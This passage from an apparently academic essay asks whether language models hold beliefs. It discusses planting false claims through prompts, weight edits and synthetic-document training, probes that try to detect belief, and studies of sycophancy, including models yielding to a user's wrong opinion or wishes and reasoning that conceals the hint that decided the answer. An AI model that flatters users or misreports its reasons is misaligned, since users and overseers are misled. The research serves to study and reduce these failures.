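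Earlier research on whether a weak model can teach a stronger one used the same form of measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes how Burns and colleagues divide the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher by the improvement it would have made if trained on correct answers. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe scale also expresses a change relative to two reference points.

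Subtracting the neutral rate matters in practice. Before training, Slocum and colleagues' model already gave many answers that fitted some of their false claims about recent events, because those claims were plausible. Without a comparison with those earlier answers, the training would have looked more effective than it was.

A spread of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model half believes the claim, because two different patterns can produce it. The model could recommend Alder 46% of the time in every setting. Or it could recommend Alder 82% of the time in the advice chat (a spread of 1) and 10% of the time on the worksheet (a spread of 0), which also averages to 46%. The tester should calculate spread separately for each setting and each consequence, and average only afterwards, if at all.

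### Ruling out other causes

#### The model may not be able to draw the inference

Someone can accept a claim and miss what follows from it, and models often do. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that combine several facts, such as the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born. It included only questions whose steps the model could answer separately. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, the same models combined two of them every time.

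A model that accepts the Alder claim could therefore easily fail to carry it into its answer about the city's fire budget. The regulator's finding in the measure of spread provides a check. If the model's answer about the budget doesn't change even when that finding supports the claim, the denominator is near zero, and the tester should drop the question instead of scoring it as a failure to spread.

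The gap between prompt and memory also affects comparisons between the investor's model and the one trained on brochures. The investor's model has the statement that Alder is safer in the conversation, where the model can easily combine it with other information, while the brochure model has it in its weights. The brochure model's claim might therefore spread less far even if its commitment were just as strong. To compare the two fairly, the tester also needs to measure how far a true claim spreads when it is stated in the prompt and how far one spreads when it is learned in training.

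A model that fails to infer a consequence can look as if it half believes the claim. Detkov and colleagues gave 15 models a list of connections between points and asked whether one point was exactly a given number of steps from another. The answers were 93–100% correct for direct neighbours but 49–56% correct at three steps, which is close to chance. Likewise, a model that is certain of the Alder claim but can't work out its distant consequences might answer "yes" half the time to a yes/no question about one of them.

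Questions that need the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty. For example, working out a premium takes arithmetic, unlike reversing a comparison. Before comparing results on these two kinds of question, a tester could check that the model gets both right equally often for a pair of makes it has no bias about. Letting the model reason in writing would make hard questions easier, but it might also expose the conflict and lead the model to change its answer, so results with and without written reasoning should be reported separately.

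#### Chance variation

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one answer to each question shows little. If the tester collects 100 answers for each of the three rates in the nursery example, the spread of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 0.15. With 20 answers each, the margin is about 0.34. It is also wider when the evidence barely changes the rate. If the regulator's finding raised the rate only from 10% to 16%, a chance change of 3 percentage points in the rate with the cue would change the spread by 0.5.

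#### The model's earlier words and the cue itself

By the time the tester asks about the nursery, the model has already called Alder safer in the investor's conversation and Birch safer in the neutral one. Its nursery answer might shift because the model is staying consistent with what it said. The model might also be responding directly to the remark about the investment, which is still in the conversation, without relying on the claim about fires.

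Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a model's earlier words. He wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 subjects, including "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". He put a first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, and then asked a different question about the same subject. The two versions differed in one word, "Yes" or "No", and nothing asked the model to be consistent. He measured the effect on the second answer as

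κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No"),

where ℓ is the log-odds of answering "Yes", the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No". If the model is evenly split after "No", a κ of 1 takes it to a 73% chance of "Yes" after "Yes".

Armstrong found this carry-over in 22 open-weight models. Its direction and size depended on how similarly the two questions' answers changed the model's internal activity, even after he allowed for similar wording, so it wasn't plain repetition. It could easily be mistaken for inference, because answers to related questions would shift in related ways.

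A tester can separate the two causes by writing the model's first answer for it, with and without the investor's remark. These invented rates show how often the model then recommends Alder for the nursery.

| | First answer: Birch is safer | First answer: Alder is safer |
|---|---|---|
| No remark about the investment | 10% | 40% |
| Remark about the investment | 16% | 46% |

The nursery rate rises from 10% to 46%, as before, but the model's earlier answer accounts for 30 of the 36 percentage points and the remark for 6. The tester wrote that answer, so it isn't evidence about batteries. Most of the spread would then come from the model sticking to its earlier words, although a model might sensibly treat its own earlier answer as the result of a check it can't repeat. If the remark had instead added 30 points regardless of the earlier answer, the model would be responding to the investor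 directly, and "Alder is safer" would have little effect on the nursery rate.

A tester can also try to switch off the carry-over in an open-weight model. Armstrong cancelled one pattern in the internal activity, which removed at least 83% of the carry-over in every model. A refined version barely harmed how well 18 of the 19 models with further training predicted ordinary text, though it changed two models' answers to questions asked on their own.

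*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a Llama model sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, and generally did so more often when a conversation kept to one topic. This is a reason to test each consequence in its own copy of the conversation, as in the Alder tests. The neutral conversation should also match the investor's in length and subject, and differ only in the remark.

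### Testing fragments on questions held back

Because a theorist can add a fragment for every awkward answer, a table of fragments needs to predict answers that its author hasn't seen. Suppose a tester asks twelve questions in each of eight settings. The tester uses the answers to six of the questions to sort the settings into an Alder group and a Birch group, and records the grouping. The other six questions then provide 48 new answers to test it against.

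If each of the model's answers were a coin toss, the sorting would still look moderately good at first. When the tester assigns each setting to whichever battery got more of its six answers, the table matches on average about 66% of the answers used to build it. It matches only about 50% of the answers to the questions held back, which shows that the earlier fit was due to chance.

Suppose the sorting puts five settings in the Alder group and three in the Birch group. In the new answers, 27 of the 30 from the Alder settings favour Alder, and 17 of the 18 from the Birch settings favour Birch. The table predicts 44 of the 48 correctly, while a rule that always guessed Alder would get 28. The tester should also try a rule that predicts a shift wherever the question's wording resembles the claim, because a shallow output could also produce some regularity.

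Which questions are held back matters as much as how many. If they only reword the first six, success on them shows little more than that the model responds similarly to similar sentences. Better questions require different inferences, or concern other things that should belong to the same fragment, such as the quality of Alder's casing. Armstrong similarly used half of his subjects to choose which parts of each model to analyse, tested those parts on the other half, and repeated this on three separate groups of 40 subjects.

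The same test applies to rival theories. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that even one number can encode any behaviour if the rules connecting it to the answers are flexible enough. So if a theorist adjusts those rules after seeing the answers, the resulting fit is not evidence that the model has a middling degree of belief.

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) gives some reason to expect that fragments will often fail. It studied how models' biased inferences depend on a pronoun that refers to someone unrelated. In 19–52% of the pairs of sentence templates it compared, the dependence on context was irreducible. The paper concludes that in these cases the model constructs the bias anew in each setting, rather than having a stable bias that context shifts. If the Alder claim behaved like this, knowing the answers in eight settings would do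 little to predict the answer in a ninth, and a table of fragments would be the wrong kind of description. However, those results concern pronouns and stereotypes, and claims about fire rates may be steadier.

### Views that behaviour cannot separate

Suppose every answer in the grid favours Alder in the advice chat and Birch on the worksheet. Elga and Rayo would describe the model with a two-row table. Schwitzgebel would say that it is in between, like Tim with his weekdays and weekends. They would expect the same answers to every further question, so asking more questions can't decide between them. The difference is whether the rows explain the answers or only restate them, as *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* and Norby object.

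Rowbottom's account, on which degree of belief shifts between settings, is just as hard to tell apart from fragmentation, because it gives the same numbers for each setting as an access table does. Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet mowing the lawn doesn't suggest a test either, because she isn't doing anything relevant at the time.

A tester also can't tell from answers alone whether the model has two stores of information or one that it can only partly access. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't see an important difference between these. They admit they have no idea what kind of evidence would show whether a person's limited access came from a bad search or from badly organised information.

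Asking a model to set its assumptions aside distinguishes supposition from belief only if the model stops supposing when asked. A model that treated even this request as part of the game would keep answering as if it believed the claim, while a model trained to be agreeable might drop a real belief on request. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that prompts can change a model's beliefs or merely lead it to play along, and that researchers often assume that a belief found in one context survives in a similar one. The request itself changes the context, so Birch in the last column of the table could mean that a supposition has ended or that another fragment has become active. A tester can reduce this uncertainty, but not remove it, by making the request in several forms.

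The private grader has a similar weakness. If the model doesn't believe that its answer will be kept from the investor, it may keep flattering, and its answers will match those of a model that believes what it says. The grid also can't distinguish a motivated compartment from two habits that training happened to reward.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. We can offer a person a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, and see which bet they take. A model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care. They recommend looking at internal activity instead, which might show whether a model has separate copies of a fact, or whether it still represents Birch as safer while it recommends Alder. This evidence would not settle the dispute between fragments and in-between belief,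 because on Schwitzgebel's superficialism a model's internals don't determine what it believes.

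## How far claims planted in a model spread, and whether they survive challenge

The broadest tests of spread use planted claims, which are false claims that researchers put into a model. Planted claims differ from biased claims because nothing like the investor's stake pushes the model towards them, and because researchers usually support them with a detailed story, whereas the investor offers no evidence. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about why a model slants its answers to suit a user. But they do provide evidence about how far a false claim spreads once it is in the context window or the weights, and what it takes to dislodge it.

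Slocum and colleagues, who trained the inverse-cube gravity model, planted 24 claims of varying plausibility. They measured belief depth, their term for how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in its ordinary training.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly at over 80 mph |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
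| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 (they rejected it) |
| Events after the data ended | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Inverse-cube gravity is in the egregious class. For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then planted the claim in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a small part of the weights to attach a new answer to a subject. For document training, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbooks and other texts that treated the claim as true,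 mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Use in tasks and estimates

Three tests measured how far the claim spread. The first gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F. The second used questions about direct effects of the claim, without mentioning the claim itself. The third required rough estimates, such as the yearly maintenance budget of bakeries, which depends on how hot their ovens run. A Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

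Prompted and document-trained models used the planted claims in all three tests, though less often when the claim was egregious. Weight-edited models mostly did not. The model trained on documents containing a false claim about gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Document-trained models gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though the invented documents were all in English.

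A model may have learned some of these consequences directly instead of inferring them, because the accounts the documents were based on described implications of each claim as well as the claim itself. Rates from the test of direct effects and the test of estimates are also hard to compare, because the judge's instructions differed. An answer that never mentioned the false claim usually counted as fitting the truth in the first test, but in the second it counted as ambiguous and the researchers dropped it.

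A model can also mention a claim that doesn't affect its answer. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the invented theory but estimated about $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which didn't use the theory. The document-trained model estimated $66 million. These are single answers, and chance could explain the gap, but they show why a tester should check the number as well as the reasoning.

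Planted claims spread further when the training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single account did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim much less in other tasks. If the Alder brochures are all alike, the model trained on them may tell every user that Alder is safer but seldom use the claim for anything else. The repetitive training set would then be enough to explain the partial spread, without a motive or a boundary between advice and calculation.

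### Prompted claims spread widely but collapse

Slocum and colleagues next challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false, asking them to find the error in a text that stated the planted claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Document-trained models kept most of their planted claims, apart from some egregious ones, and often argued back. Prompted models frequently gave up the claims.

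The Kansas case shows that a prompted claim can disappear completely when challenged. The prompted model first gave the result as 52% to 48% in favor of the amendment. When the researchers asked what was wrong with that answer, it replied that voters had rejected the amendment, with 59% against, so the correct result had been available to it when it gave the false one.

Models given a claim in a prompt used it in many kinds of answer but often dropped it under scrutiny, so supposition is the reading that fits best. As a control, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions and dropped it when asked to scrutinize it, much as the prompted models did. But a lightly held belief could behave the same way. Someone who has a fact from only one source may use it freely and give it up as soon as someone questions it.

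Document training seems to do more than teach a model to pretend. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model mostly dropped the subtle claims and the false claims about earlier events, while document-trained models kept them much more often. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. The claim disappeared once they removed the instruction. But when they put a warning on every training document that its contents were false, the model still absorbed all but the egregious claims. The contrast is clear, but the explanation for it is a guess. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in pretence changes whatever the model uses for role play and leaves its ordinary answers alone.

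Longer reasoning had little effect on document-trained claims. The researchers gave a Qwen reasoning model six of the claims and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, including asking it to spend a full working day on the question. It changed its answer partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F and compared this with 450°F, but its answer was still 450°F. The error therefore didn't depend on keeping the two temperatures apart, as it would if the model's beliefs were fragmented. The longest reasoning in these tests was only about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which the model began repeating itself. Models that reason productively for much longer might do better.

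Evidence from an apparent web search was much more effective than argument at getting document-trained models to drop a planted claim. They often dropped it when a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. But unedited models adopted a falsehood to a similar extent when the same tool returned a detailed false account. So dropping a claim after reading a document doesn't show that a model never held it, because models also give up what they learned in ordinary training.

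### Weight edits often install a single link

Slocum and colleagues found that weight editing failed differently, often installing one aspect or consequence of a claim without changing the rest of the model's answers. They broke each account into many single-sentence edits, and adding more didn't reliably help.

The way these methods work helps to explain this. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe edits that treat one layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads "Chrome", its activity forms a list of numbers k, the key. The layer's weights W turn the key into another list v, the value, which leads the model to name Google as the developer. To make the model answer Apple, the editor finds a change Δ in the weights that produces a new value v*:

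(W + Δ)k = v*

The smallest change that achieves this is

Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k),

where k · k multiplies the key by itself, number by number, and adds up the results. For any other subject, with key k₂, the layer's output then changes by

Δk₂ = (v* − v) × (k · k₂) / (k · k).

If the two keys don't overlap, k · k₂ is zero and nothing changes. If someone asks the edited model which browsers Apple has developed, the lookup starts from Apple, whose key may have little in common with Chrome's, so the model can easily leave Chrome out. AlphaEdit goes further by restricting Δ to have as little effect as possible on keys from existing knowledge. This protects unrelated facts, but it can also protect facts that someone who believed the edited claim would revise.

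In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for measuring whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's sibling. The benchmark also includes questions about the same person that the edit should not affect.

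*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compared several methods on 100 of these edits. A perfect score in the table is 1. ROME is an older weight-editing method, while WISE and INLAY store new facts outside the original weights.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New fact placed in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| WISE | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| INLAY | 0.23 | 0.29 |
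| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| No edit | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On another benchmark, which tests recall of the edited fact itself, AlphaEdit succeeded 89% of the time in GPT-J, yet the edited model improved very little on the fact's consequences. In Qwen2.5, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited. These are small models, and even stating the fact in the prompt produced scores below 50%.

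A weight edit of this kind fits the shallow-output reading, particularly the version on which the model has learned a narrow association. It fits the fragment reading less well, because a fragment is supposed to hold a body of information, and here one answer changes while its neighbours stay the same. INLAY changes the output directly, without altering the model's weights. When a question matches a stored fact, it raises the scores of the words in the stored answer as the model is about to write. INLAY still beat both weight editors on RippleEdits, a test of spread, so a modest improvement on that test is weak evidence of belief.

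The lead of the prompt is equally ambiguous, because models combine facts more easily when the prompt states them, as Detkov and colleagues found.

### What the gravity model might believe

The gravity model, which used the inverse-cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a text, most closely resembles the Alder model. A fragment theorist can say that one body of information guides the model when it solves problems and another when it checks statements. The model's estimate about distant planets also changed, which supports this reading because it shows that several kinds of use shifted together. Schwitzgebel could say that the model is in between believing the law and not believing it, since it relies on the law as a believer would but also denies it, which a believer normally wouldn't do.

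A simpler explanation is that the model believed the law with less than full confidence. The request for criticism was not neutral. It told the model that a different model "with some false beliefs" had written the text, and asked what was false. Suppose the gravity model is 80% confident in the inverse-cube law, and that the text makes four other statements, each of which it is 99% sure of. If the statements are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is false is

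1 − 0.8 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.23.

If there is an error somewhere, the chance that the gravity claim is false is 0.20 / 0.23, or about 86%. A model could therefore use the law in every physics problem because it thinks the law is probably right, and still reasonably pick it as the mistake. This would also explain why document-trained models usually failed to spot the more plausible planted claims, which would have stood out less from the sentences around them.

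One could test this by adding an unrelated, obvious error to the text. A model that believes the inverse-cube law fairly confidently should point out that error and not object to the law. If it still rejected the law, a single degree of belief would no longer explain its behaviour, and fragmented or in-between belief would become much more plausible. The same control would improve the criticism task in the Alder test.

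### Why the probes do not settle it

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes to the planted claims. On each question, they counted the planted claim as successful only when the probe rated the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Both document training and prompting achieved this for most claims outside the egregious class.

The prompting result makes it harder to treat the probe as a belief detector. If its scores reveal belief, the prompted models believed claims that they gave up under mild pressure. The scores may instead follow what the context presents as true, which would fit the swings that Lampinen and colleagues saw during role play. Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play prompts barely moved the scores, perhaps because they assigned the model a role, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts tried to persuade it.

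When statements were written as ordinary chat answers, the same probes often classified the planted claims as true even in the unedited model, which had never been trained on them as facts. A high score in that format therefore can't be evidence that the planting worked.

For a stricter test, the researchers trained "adversarial probes" to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model by the same method, then added 20 topics about which they had planted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the planted truths so that the probe would not simply learn to recognise material from synthetic documents.

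These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they failed on all the claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left the planted truths out of the training set, the probes identified more of the claims about earlier events, so they probably rely partly on traces left by the planting itself.

A model may believe a planted falsehood even if a probe can distinguish it from a truth. When the researchers examined what one adversarial probe relied on, they found that it associated planted falsehoods with hypothetical scenarios, and truths with things that are normal or conventional. We would expect the link to hypotheticals if the model were only supposing the claims. The link to normality probably arose because the synthetic documents kept describing their claims as surprising, and a model can believe a claim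 while representing it as surprising.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove much. The claims that went undetected were the most plausible ones, and the model had no contrary information about the most recent events. The investor's claim is different, because the Alder model can still produce the true fire rates.

### Logic, similarity and plain damage

Changing one fact in a model can also disturb facts that have nothing to do with it. To study this, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, looked at unlearning, which is training a model to lose knowledge, here about biological weapons. They grouped 352,961 questions by how close each was in meaning to a topic the model was supposed to forget. The ripple at distance x is the average, over all topics at that distance, of

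accuracy before − accuracy after.

With eight unlearning methods, models generally lost the most knowledge near the target and less with distance. Each method had its own pattern, which stayed nearly the same for the two methods tested on other models. The spread of planted claims may also vary by method, given how differently prompting, editing and document training behaved in the same Llama model. If so, the pattern of a claim's spread may reflect how the claim was planted more than how the model organises its beliefs.

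The unlearning also depended heavily on wording. Models lost much more accuracy on the original test questions than on new questions about the same topics. A change in a model's answers to particular questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean a change in what it knows or believes. The measure of distance has a similar weakness because it is based on the similarity of Wikipedia articles. For example, the near neighbours of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, include an album of the same name and the blood orange.

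Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, instead measured distance in FactProp, a graph that links 432,562 facts by the people, places and things they share. They fine-tuned models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and counted how many other answers flipped from correct to wrong. In one Qwen model, 93.9% of the facts one link away flipped, as did 74.6% of those five links away. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to flip. Similarity between names barely predicted whether a fact flipped (correlation 0.05).

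Belief in the false replacement can't explain flips on this scale, because hardly anything five links from the capital of France depends on which city it is. In a separate test, the researchers made 100 false updates to the same Qwen model and asked about facts that shared no people, places or things with them. Even so, nearly 90% of the model's correct answers became wrong. The figure was only 9.3% for a Gemma model on another set of updates, so the damage varies widely, but damage as large as Qwen's looks like general disruption from the training.

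For weight edits, the model's internal activity predicts side effects much better than names do. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the activity for two facts was before any edit, then edited one fact and recorded how much the model's response to the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Some pairs had no evident connection, such as a fact about politics and one about music. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation, but the result is what the formula for Δk₂ predicts. The more two keys overlap, the more an edit to one fact disturbs the other, whether or not one fact follows from the other.

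So weight edits spread mainly by similarity and mostly fail to reach what the new fact entails. Prompts and varied documents are much better at spreading a claim to its consequences. To tell the two kinds of spread apart, a tester has to record which way each answer moves. FactProp counts any wrong answer as a flip, and Baser and colleagues measured only the size of a change. Suppose a developer trains a model on Alder brochures, and the premium it quotes for Alder falls from $60 to $30. We would expect this if the model had swapped the two fire rates. If it instead quotes $85 for both makes, the training has probably damaged its memory of the fire rates or its arithmetic.

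## Whether a swayed model changes more than its stated answer

Studies of sycophancy use a user's opinion or wishes as the cue, which is the kind of cue that sways the Alder model, unlike those in the experiments with planted claims. But most of these studies record only one answer to each question, so we can learn more from them about why a model goes along with the user than about what else changes when it does.

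### Answers that only a grader sees

Shapira and colleagues ran the private-grader test for flattery on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence in which the user endorsed the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it.

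The user's mistake pulled answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions. A model that ignored the instructions about the audience would give the same result, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer, and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response. The models identified the recipient correctly and used that information when it affected their points.

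This counts against the version of the shallow reading in which the model still represents the right answer internally but states a wrong one because the user favors it. Another of their tests also counts against it. In that test, the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers. When models changed their answer, they switched to the source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

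A trained habit of agreeing is harder to rule out, because a model that agrees automatically will do so whether or not the user can see its answer. The prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have weakened any effort to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

Changing the audience can't rule out the supposition reading, in which the model takes the user's answer as a working premise. Such a model has no reason to drop the answer when the reader changes, and neither does a model that has come to believe it, because neither condition included an invitation to set the user's suggestion aside.

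Other studies did find that the audience matters. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' moral judgments in replies to a user with their independent evaluations of the case. The most common change was from blaming the user to clearing them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models went along with a group more when the condition involved evaluation. *BASIL* (2025) reports that a user's belief moves models' probabilities more than a third party's does. Perhaps models accommodate people more on moral questions, which leave more room for kindness than questions of fact. The Alder case involves both, since fire rates are facts and the nursery recommendation is advice.

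### Opinions, wishes and the weights behind them

The users in the audience test stated an opinion about the answer, whereas the investor only mentions a stake. Shapira and colleagues came closer to the investor's case in a separate experiment on two small open models, a Llama and a Qwen. Some users in that experiment said only that a certain answer would please them or make their argument work, without giving a view on what was true.

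The main purpose of this experiment was to find the weights that support sycophancy. The researchers gave each weight w the score

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the sycophantic answer, so a higher ℓ means a less likely answer. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which ℓ changes with w. The score therefore estimates how much ℓ would rise if w became zero. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, the researchers set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, about one in ten million. For comparison, they also tried leaving the weights alone and adding an instruction against sycophancy. The table shows how often the user's influence changed a correct answer.

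| Model and cue | Original model | 1,000 weights removed | Instruction against sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, user states a view or a doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% | 21.8% |
| Llama, user wishes for an answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen, user states a view or a doubt | 51.3% | 29.4% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, user wishes for an answer | 73.6% | 36.0% | 41.8% |

Removing 1,000 similar weights at random made almost no difference.

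Wishes changed at least as many answers as opinions did, and in Qwen many more. A wish isn't evidence about a science question, so giving the user's testimony too much weight can't explain this. Pleasing the user is a better explanation here than it was in the audience test. The instruction also reduced the effect of wishes much more than that of opinions, and an answer that an instruction removes so easily looks more like flattery or supposition than belief. But the same instruction cut Llama's score on a general academic test from 57.0% to 35.9%, so it did more than remove sycophancy. The audience test used only opinions, so it doesn't show whether a frontier model told of the investor's wish would still favour Alder when the investor wasn't looking.

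Removing the weights also made the models less responsive to good sources. When Llama's first answer was wrong, a correct suggestion from a reliable source raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 in the original model but by only 2.86 in the altered one. The researchers then selected a new set of 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources and no user opinions. About a third of these were also in the original set, compared with almost none expected by chance. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so responding to user opinions and responding to reliable sources seem to depend on only some of the same weights.

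The frontier models show a similar connection. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates include correct suggestions as well as false ones, because on half of the questions the model had first answered wrongly and was then given the right answer. But even if Sonnet 5 adopted every correct suggestion from the user, it must have adopted at least 56% of the wrong ones to average 78%.

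If following a user works partly like following a textbook, it would be odd to call one result a belief and the other a pretence without further evidence. Both could be suppositions, if the model is just reasoning from whatever the context asserts. To decide, we would need to know what else changes with the answer, but these tests recorded only one option letter per question.

### What happens before the answer

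Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that three small open models swayed by a user's wrong opinion did not first retrieve the right answer. We might expect them to do so if they knew that answer and were covering it up. The researchers ran the same question with and without the opinion, then copied internal activity from the run without it into the run with it, one layer at a time. In the Llama model, this began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, although the model didn't start to settle on any answer until layer 17. The opinion was therefore affecting the computation before the model retrieved an answer, and the later layers then retrieved the wrong one.

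Disabling a small group of components that carried the opinion removed most of Llama's sycophancy and left its accuracy on ordinary questions almost intact. The fact was still in the weights, but the model failed to use it when the opinion was present. This resembles the film viewer who knew that computers need electricity but went upstairs anyway, and it fits an access table better than it fits a lie. However, Chen and colleagues looked at one answer at a time and didn't test whether related claims changed with it, so their result isn't evidence of a whole fragment.

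When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different components suppressed the correct answer the model had already given. This is closer to hiding the correct answer, so the two kinds of pressure may need different explanations. In the first case, the correct answer could also have been present in a form the researchers' methods didn't detect.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested three small models that reason in writing before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's suggestion or a label marking one option as correct. If a model switched to the hinted option, they called its reasoning "motivated". They kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint, and trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to predict when the reasoning was motivated.

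The classifiers reached an AUC of 65–82% before the model had written any reasoning. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random case that will switch higher than a random case that won't, so 50% is guessing. Classifiers that used the activity at the end of the reasoning were better at recognising when an answer depended on the hint than GPT-5 nano, a separate model that could read the whole text. So a tester can't rely on the Alder model's written reasons to show whether the investor's remark decided its recommendation.

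Early detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves its answer, since someone who trusts an expert may also know what they will conclude before they begin to explain it. The label "motivated" means only that the answer switched, not that the model wants a particular conclusion. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion, including cues that lead people to side with their party. The models' opinions didn't follow the human pattern. This is weak evidence against motivated compartments in models, since a model without a party has little reason for party loyalty.

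Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that, at the end of the reasoning, a classifier could identify the hinted option in the Qwen and Gemma models more than 86% of the time. It remained accurate when the model had rejected the hint, so a model can keep track of a claim without accepting it. Traces of "Alder is safer" in the model's activity after the investor's remark would therefore not be enough to show that the model took the claim to be true.

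In one set of tests on the Qwen model, the classifier's accuracy started at 99%, fell almost to the guessing rate of 25% midway through the reasoning and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes responses whose reasoning reaches one conclusion but whose last line gives the opposite answer. These are the clearest examples of a shallow output in this research, because the user's view changed the final answer but not the reasoning that should support it.

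Models can also retain knowledge that contradicts their answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that models trained to censor political topics sometimes correctly state facts they usually deny. But retained knowledge doesn't settle what such a model believes, because a fragmented believer would also keep the true information and use it only some of the time.

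### Statements and actions after persuasion

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured actions as well as statements. Two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In another experiment, the same models and two others read political books and speeches. Before and after the conversation or reading, each model chose between two opposing statements. It also either described what it would do in a given situation or carried out a task with software tools, and a separate model judged which side the action favoured.

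The table gives the share of items on which the model changed sides. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts and data. If the statements and actions cover the same items, these shares limit how often both could have changed, as the last column shows.

| Model and activity | Statement changed | Action changed | Both changed (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 16.0–43.3% |
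| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 0–40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion | 27.2% | 37.8% | 0–27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% | 0–24.9% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in statements often carry over into behaviour, though not always to the same degree. We can't tell from the totals whether this holds for individual items. After persuasion, anywhere from fewer than half to all of GPT-5's changed actions may have come with a changed statement on the same item. For Claude Sonnet 4 after debate, at least 15.1% of items must have had a changed action and an unchanged statement, whereas a shallow output would produce a changed statement and an unchanged action.

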